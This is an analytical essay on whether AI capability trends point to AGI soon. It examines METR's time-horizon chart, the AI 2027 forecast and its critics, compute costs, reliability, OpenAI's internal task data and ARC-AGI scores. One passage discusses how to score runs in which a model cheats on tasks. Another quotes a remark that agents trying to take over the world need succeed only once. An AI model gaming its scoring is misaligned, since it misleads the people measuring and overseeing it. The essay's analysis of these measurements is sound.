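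A growth trend may not be enough like a geyser for the comparison to hold. In a Hacker News thread with the same title as the essay, *The sigmoids won't save you*, a commenter objected that trends are not static objects to which Lindy's Law applies. The objection has merit, because someone who studies a trend because it has become spectacular has not arrived at a random moment. A trend that needs several times more chips every year also gets closer to its limits as it ages, whereas a geyser's cycle does not strain any resource as it ages.

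Alexander offers the rule only for cases of complete ignorance, and says that forecasters do know some things, such as what data centres cost. His argument counters a confident claim that the trend is about to bend. It gives little support to a forecaster who needs the trend to last until a particular year, and it doesn't refute Marcus's more cautious statement that nobody knows whether the curves will keep going.

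### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The choice of curve matters most when forecasters use it to predict a date. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario with a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached a length the forecasters thought sufficient. They gave 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

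Two months later a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique, and the curve was the main target. With the forecasters' starting value of 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The next table compares this with a steady doubling from the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes, and leaves out the further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

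| Horizon required | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 42 months | 28 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 58 months | 34 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 82 months | 38 months |
| Unlimited | never | 45 months |

The choice of threshold moves the date by years on the steady curve, as it does with METR's own trend, but it hardly matters on the superexponential curve, which reaches every threshold within the same 45 months. titotal pointed out that even the starting horizon doesn't affect when that curve reaches infinity, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

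The forecasters replied in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the objection about nanoseconds. But the time at which the horizon becomes infinite still depends on the 10%, which they chose with little evidence. Their newer median of 8% moves that time from 45 months to 56, and the 15% they had used for a graph on their website would move it to 30.

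They give two arguments for expecting superexponential growth. One, which METR also made in its original paper, is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, and a curve that doubles at a steady pace never reaches infinity. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that such an AI will arrive, so it gives someone who doubts that AGI is coming soon no reason to expect the curve to steepen soon.

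The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from very long tasks to even longer ones takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another. A reader of an essay by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, objected that a junior software developer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks does not automatically become as good as a senior developer at guiding a huge project over several years.

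The AI Futures Project conceded much of the criticism. titotal had found that the model gave implausible values for the past when run backwards. The cause was a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research, and fixing it alone moved the median date nine months later. A graph that members of the group had circulated alongside new METR results did not come from the model, and the code that drew it also had a bug. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After it addressed both critics' points and made a few fixes of its own, the median date for a superhuman coder under one forecaster's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Measured from publication, the median wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55.

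The AI Futures Project kept the curve and, on reflection, thought it deserved more than the original 45%, though it bases this on the two arguments above and regards the recent data as weak evidence for the curve. It also defended modelling. A student deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some view of when AGI will arrive, and the project thinks a flawed model combined with intuition serves that student better than intuition alone.

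titotal declined to offer a rival model and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. titotal had shown that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to completely different futures, and the forecasters wrote that they agreed with that section and liked it. Since the data don't choose between the curves, the date in such a forecast comes largely from the reasons for preferring one of them. (How the scenario's own predictions have fared is a separate matter, taken up later.)

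### Whether longer tasks are getting too expensive

Forecasts can improve on curve-fitting by examining the resources that growth requires. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much it costs to have an AI do an hour's worth of human work. He notes that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and now produce about 100,000 times as much text per task. METR reports the best performance it can get from a model regardless of cost, so its chart could keep rising even if the work became too expensive for anyone to buy. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

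METR had published a chart of how several models' time horizons grow with spending on a task. For each model, Ord found a "sweet spot", where an hour's worth of work is cheapest, and a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

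Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He cautions that the chart covered few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that OpenAI's prices may have been overestimates.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to that of a person doing the same task has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when it capped AI spending on each task at one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months.

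Both findings can be true. Pushing any one model to its limit quickly gets expensive, as Ord's figures show, but the next model does the same work for less. Premise 2 depends more on the change from one model to the next, and the spending cap tests that change directly, so the evidence currently favours Redwood Research.

Ord also argues that training yields diminishing returns. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he finds that adding computation to reinforcement learning improves models much more slowly than adding it to ordinary training on text or letting a finished model work for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports his estimate that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100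 times more when the model is in use. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this estimate are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. But a falling cost for existing abilities doesn't guarantee that the next level will be affordable, and the spending cap in Redwood Research's test covered the cost of using models but not of training them.

### Chips, money and power

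By O'Neill and colleagues' figures, the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, a four- to fivefold increase each year. The price of computation has historically fallen by about 30% a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026). Together these figures imply that spending on the largest training runs must rise roughly 2.8- to 3.7-fold a year for the trend to continue.

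So far the industry's revenue has grown about that fast. Todd estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

There were also signs of strain. In the four months before Todd wrote, the price of computation rose by 30%, the first sharp increase after years of decline. If AI work has become valuable enough to bid up the price of chips, that will pay for more data centres, but it also means chips are scarce now. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which Todd thinks could not last because there was too little computation to serve the demand. He also suspects Claude Mythos Preview owed part of its lead to an unusually large jump in training computation. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which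 suggests a model about five times the size, and a company can't repeat an increase that large every few months.

Money and electricity limit how long this growth can last. If costs grow 2.8-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $22 billion in three years and about $30 trillion in ten, roughly the annual output of the United States. If chips' energy efficiency improves no faster than their performance per dollar, a run that draws 100 megawatts today would need 2.2 gigawatts in three years, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, unless the developer let it run for longer. Growth in these inputs must therefore slow well within a decade. Better algorithms, including any that AI systems discover, could keep ability growing for some time after that.

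A limit several years away doesn't support the claim that growth will stop soon. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would pass a working year in 2028. Todd expects something like AGI in three to four years if the trends merely continue, and enough funding for that is at least conceivable while revenue keeps tripling. To argue for a plateau before then, a skeptic has to show that power and chips will run short before money does, or that extra computation will soon improve AI much less than it used to.

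## Do the growth curves measure general ability?

Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling and passes a working year in 2028, AGI would be close only if the length of the software tasks a model can finish tracks its ability at other kinds of work (premise 3). Most critics of the chart dispute this premise, and METR had already listed many of their objections as caveats.

### Software tasks with clear answers

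Steve Newman complained in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) that people were treating METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. By AGI he meant AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. This reading left out METR's condition and its restriction to software. METR had written that if its results generalised to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years.

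Newman gave several reasons to keep them. METR's tasks come mostly from the fields where LLMs are strongest. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often handle a 50-minute coding task, yet it failed almost all of ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of visual puzzles that people can often solve in a few minutes. Progress in other fields might also be slower. Newman compared this to manufacturing, where transistors, solar panels and wind turbines all get cheaper as production grows, but at different rates.

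He also thought the study counted against the most aggressive forecasts, because it projected that AI was still years from completing even month-long software tasks. That argument is weaker now, since at the current pace METR's horizon would reach a working month in the middle of 2027, a little over two years after the study. But the faster pace doesn't resolve his doubts about other kinds of work, and it may strengthen them. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that calls METR's measure the best benchmark available, points out that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding. If that focus explains some of the acceleration, fields that get less attention will have gained less.

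METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Its original paper, which Witkin quotes at length, lists ways the tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every answer, the model works alone, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a mistake. METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar results for its tidier and messier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy work, but it tested no tasks from the upper half of the scale.

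Automatic scoring can pass work that a person would reject. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), the people who maintain software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Their reasons were poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. (Maintainers turn down some human-written changes too, so not all of that half reflects a weakness of AI.)

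Tasks that a program can score are also easier to train on. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

METR included some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. One round of results can't show how fast models are improving at such work.

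Another METR experiment hints that newer models are getting better at speeding up AI training. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that fail, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

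METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. It ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best models achieved more than people only on small budgets. The project is open-ended, but the fastest time still wins, so it tests a model's ability to search for ideas more than its judgment about which goals are worth pursuing.

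### Few long tasks and noisy estimates

Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. Some ranges contained very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six between two and four hours in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The model failed all six, and the essay suggests this may be because Anthropic was careful about hacking skills for safety reasons. A developer could instead lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

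Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but to the extent that their lengths are estimates, the newest horizons depend on how accurately METR judged the time people would need.

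The shortage of long tasks is also why METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The published figure is now about 12 hours. The interval spans almost four doublings, or 15 months of growth at the current pace, so the latest point on the chart is weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

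Cheating is a bigger problem, because it can push the estimates in one direction. METR must decide how to count runs in which a model games the scoring. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly in five attempts, cheats in two and fails in three. On the simple logistic curve described earlier, with b at 1, its horizon is 16 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 27 hours if it discards the two runs, and 37 hours if it counts them as successes. The choice matters most for long tasks, because there are few other results to outweigh it.

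Witkin complains that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. This would affect the level of the chart more than its slope. If those people were too slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would still be right. The trend would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task.

The time a task takes people may be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Ord notes in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that rote mathematics takes people very long and AI hardly any time, while AI fails at some spatial problems that people solve at once. He still thinks the clear trend line suggests that METR is measuring something real. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject the premise of the graph but praise the "admirable care" that went into METR's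 107 problems. They complain that METR, in its blog and tweets, left out the qualifications in its technical paper and claimed far more than the study supports.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Marcus calls 50% a low bar because he thinks the key problem with generative AI is reliability. METR has published horizons at 80%, but he points out that there are none at 95% or 99%.

METR uses a 50% success rate because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. The bar is also higher than it sounds, because the people METR timed often failed too. Ord reads METR's data as showing that people succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. But much useful work needs a far higher success rate.

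Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Suppose a model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decaying in every minute. Its 50% horizon H is then a half-life. The model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of length H, a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long, and in general a chance of 2^(−L/H) at length L. This explains why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. The longest task the model can complete with success rate p is

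H × log₂(1/p).

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, so the formula gives it a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% success and 14 minutes at 99%.

METR measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which is below the prediction, as is Naam's figure of 4 hours. The mismatch suggests that the risk of failure is not constant. The model fails more often than Ord's formula predicts on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and if the risk falls as a task goes on, it would fail less often than predicted on longer ones. Ord had already accepted this pattern by the time METR tested the model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the formula. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(L/H)^k), where L is the task's length and H is the model's 50% horizon. When k is 1 the risk is constant, and when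 k is below 1 the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6.

| Success required | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | about 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | no data |

The measured 80% horizon corresponds to a k of about 0.7, but results for a single model are too noisy for the difference from 0.6 to mean much. The 99% row is more worrying, because Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, which would be about 17 minutes here. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

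A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain why the risk falls. Models tend to fail at hard tasks early, so the attempts that survive are mostly at easier ones. This would fit METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting around two hours and always failed on another third. If so, people who learn which tasks suit a model can get much better results than the average, while others will keep seeing it fail at short and apparently simple requests.

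Reliability also improves over time. METR's original study found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. If the 99% horizon grows at the same pace, it will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, assuming constant risk, or about ten if k is 0.6. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of two to three and a half years. Marcus is right that the 50% chart doesn't measure reliability, but on these assumptions the proponents' argument still stands, with a later date.

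It is much less clear whether reliability is improving that fast outside software. A new benchmark, ShellBench, tests agents on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one case, agents failed to account for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time.

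The reliability needed depends on the use. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay pointed out that 50% success is transformative when a person checks the output first, and a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. Some dangers require far less reliability. The emptysqua.re post *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that agents trying to take over the world would need to succeed only once.

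### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Data from real work test premise 3 more directly, since nobody designed the tasks for a benchmark. OpenAI first published such data in September 2026. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at what its researchers asked of them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably take. It left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Of the successful tasks that would probably take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

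In figures published in November, OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents complete tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ greatly by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates by broader category, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Some of this spread may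 come from differences in task length, but a single time horizon would still hide a lot of it.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would inflate the later figures, or started delegating harder ones, which would lower them. The agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, so researchers did delegate more. Researchers can find the agents useful despite their modest success rates. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

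The most detailed attack on METR's chart, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model.

He compares these figures with what benchmarks predict. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a new model's ECI score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. That estimate was 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google, which implies predictions of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated them by a factor of more than 100.

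Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards before making the comparison, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests and the agents' tools sometimes fail. METR writes its instructions to be unambiguous, so the comparison would be unfair to the agents without an adjustment. Naam says that uncertainty about the size of the adjustment barely affects his overall conclusions.

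Naam discusses another difference but doesn't correct for it. METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the field could often finish much faster, up to ten times faster by METR's estimate. OpenAI's time estimates may assume a person with more of that knowledge, in which case a ten-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. He correctly replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold, but if the full factor of ten applies, they shrink to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, or roughly two doublings each.

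OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure of 16 minutes. The check assumes that a typical task in each range sits at its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one. A logistic curve of METR's kind through the two October rates then gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This makes Naam's figure plausible, although his is adjusted and this one is not. The difference suggests that his method gives a lower figure before adjustment. The check is fragile because it extends a curve from two groups of long tasks down to much shorter ones. If the rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

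### Whether the gap is closing

A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months if AI improves as fast at real work as on the benchmark. Naam accepts this arithmetic but claims, more seriously, that AI is improving more slowly at real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario predict. If that continues, the gap will widen and METR's chart will become a worse guide to real work.

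The published rates for March and October give a mixed picture. The next table applies the same rough fit to both months. The first two rows use OpenAI's rates as published, and the last two assume that 15% of requests were impossible for any agent to complete. (The 15% is purely illustrative and is not Naam's figure.)

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
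|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, rates as published | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success, rates as published | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% success, 15% of requests impossible | 65 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes | 4 months |
| 80% success, 15% of requests impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

At 50% success, AI performance on real work seems to be improving almost as fast as on the benchmarks. iXBT reports that the models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months. The 80% horizon grows more slowly in both versions of the calculation, as Naam says, but how much more slowly depends on the share of requests that are impossible. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80%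 overall. Better models then raise the 50% horizon long before they raise the 80% horizon much. Naam allows for impossible requests, but the size of the allowance affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its length, and the growth rate matters more to his argument.

He also relies on a period of only four months, a single doubling on METR's trend. In July and August, OpenAI restricted work with its most capable models after a security incident. This may have changed which models its researchers used and what they used them for.

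Although growth is comparable, the horizons differ in length. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, 11 to 18 times the 50% horizon in the table, so anyone who uses METR's chart to judge how long a job they can hand to an AI today will greatly overestimate it. OpenAI's figures also don't settle premise 3 for other occupations. AI research is close to the work METR tests, so comparable growth there is weak evidence about growth in law or nursing.

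Neither METR, the AI Futures Project nor Todd appears to have answered Naam directly by late November, though they had had little time, since he published on the same day as METR's update. Parts of an answer were already in print. METR expects horizons to differ widely between kinds of work, and Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters had warned of a large gap between benchmark times and real ones. Todd's estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours is harder to defend as a description of real work, because he derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index using the kind of conversion that Naam disputes.

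Later figures from OpenAI could help decide between them. If the 50% horizon on its internal tasks doubles every four months, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks should rise from 35% to about 52% by April 2027. If the horizon doubles only once a year, the rate should be about 40%.

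## Can present methods reach AGI?

A trend can climb for years and still stop short of AGI if LLMs lack something that more training can't supply. Premise 4 says that present methods can cover the remaining distance. People who say that "LLMs won't get us to AGI" may be making any of three claims:

- Scaling alone will not suffice. More computation, data and parameters, spent on the same training on text, will not produce AGI.
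- LLMs will not suffice, even after reinforcement learning and with tools such as code interpreters.
- Neural networks will not suffice without components of a different kind, such as explicit symbols and rules.

The claim that LLMs cannot reach AGI could be false even if neural networks alone cannot reach it. For example, an LLM might reach AGI by writing programs for an interpreter to run and sending its reasoning to a proof checker. Both tools work with explicit symbols and rules, so this would not show that neural networks can reach AGI alone.

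### Who makes which claim

Few developers still rely on scaling alone. TheSequence observes that leading models in 2026 still contain a transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs since 2017, but that their main improvements come from better data, reinforcement learning, tools, memory and verification. Sam Altman expects someone to find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on their predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, contrasts this with Altman's statement 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman concedes less than the title suggests, since a better architecture may exist without being necessary for AGI. Even if he had conceded that AGI needs major breakthroughs beyond scaling, this would weaken premise 4 only slightly, because present methods already include much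 more than scaling.

Yann LeCun makes the claim about LLMs. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems with a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that a system can use to predict the results of its actions, and he thinks text is too poor a source for learning one. He has also argued that LLMs are bound to fail at long answers. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

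(1 − e)^n.

If e is one in 10,000, the chance is 37% for 10,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 100,000 tokens. The formula therefore predicts that models will keep failing at long tasks unless errors become extremely rare. But METR has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, probably because they now notice and correct many of their own mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do. LeCun's argument about world models doesn't depend on the formula.

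Other critics stress that LLMs lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Developers freeze an LLM's parameters before release, so whatever it picks up in a conversation is lost unless software saves notes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the lack of continual learning among the shortcomings that a panel of 24 researchers identified, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory of past events.

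Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued over the researcher Steven Byrnes's claim that a system trained to imitate can't become a true continual learner. One replied that the obstacle is mostly commercial, since a customer whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model. Another thought slow learning would be nearly useless, because an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee picks up after five or ten. METR's chart can't settle the argument, because its human times are for people new to the project, so its tasks give little advantage to anyone who has learned on the job.

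Gary Marcus comes closest to the claim about neural networks. He told the Royal Society that LLMs often have trouble outside their training data, and that he had written about this problem in 1998. According to R&D World, he thinks predicting sequences is only one of the things a mind does, and he favours hybrid systems made of different parts. OpenAI is betting on the opposite approach. Greg Brockman describes speech, images and text as more or less one model, and OpenAI pulled back from its video generator Sora partly because it was built on a separate line of technology.

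Marcus doesn't think neural networks are useless, since he wants to combine them with something else. Scott Alexander replies to people who do think so that the human brain is a neural network and is a general intelligence. That shows that some neural network can be generally intelligent, though perhaps not one that present methods can train. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to skeptics, also rejects the idea that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) makes rejecting that idea a condition of responsible skepticism.

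### What 76% of researchers doubted

Skeptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% had academic backgrounds and 19% had corporate ones, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder.

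That wording doesn't separate the three claims. A respondent who thought bigger models would fail and one who thought all of deep learning would fail could both have answered "very unlikely". The Decoder's headline presented the result as doubt about language models, which the wording doesn't mention. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* described it as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. But "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning and tools, in which case most respondents rejected premise 4 outright.

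The survey is good evidence that only a minority of academics were confident in scaling in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the respondents hadn't seen most of the results that are now relevant.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed a test of intelligence, which he defines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. Under this definition, a program may have little intelligence even if it is very good at chess, because it may have played more games than any person could in a lifetime.

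Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The scored puzzles are kept off the internet so that memorising them can't help. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small interactive games without instructions, so the system has to discover the goal and the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

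The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, except the ARC-AGI-2 score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google published.

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o (2024): 5% | o3 (December 2024): 75.7%; Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026): 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | LLMs without reasoning: 0%; reasoning models: below 10% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026): 77.1% |
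| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026): 30.2%; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 62.7% |

The results supported the claim that scaling alone would not be enough. Developers scaled up their models enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles rose by only five points. The large gain came with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Not all of that gain came from better reasoning, because OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and suggested that it searched through possible lines of reasoning, which is close to the approach he had recommended.

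The claim about LLMs has held up less well. o3 and its successors are LLMs with further training, and it took about five years for a leading model to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet's distinction still holds, though. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% on its games, all of which people could solve, though it had scored 98% on the first version. Its skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle had barely carried over to another. If LLMs handle only what resembles their training data, each new kind of task should be hard until developers prepare for it, and that is roughly what has happened. But developers now need only months to prepare, so this weakness may slow progress less than Chollet's argument once suggested.

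GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects any developer's model to the games. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The context is the text a model can take into account at once, and a long game can fill it. OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web replied with the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model".

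The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5. The 99.9% is more relevant to premise 4, because present methods include the software around a model. It also suggests that better management of notes can replace some of the missing continual learning, at least during a game. But most jobs lack a game's definite goal and quick feedback, so even 99.9% doesn't make Astra an AGI. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra is one.

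### Two famous problems in three months

ARC-AGI's puzzles are new, but people find them easy. In 2026 AI also contributed to problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Two of them are Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

In September OpenAI said that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Williams calls the result a computer-checked proof that appears to solve the problem. In November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it (Head Topics, *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

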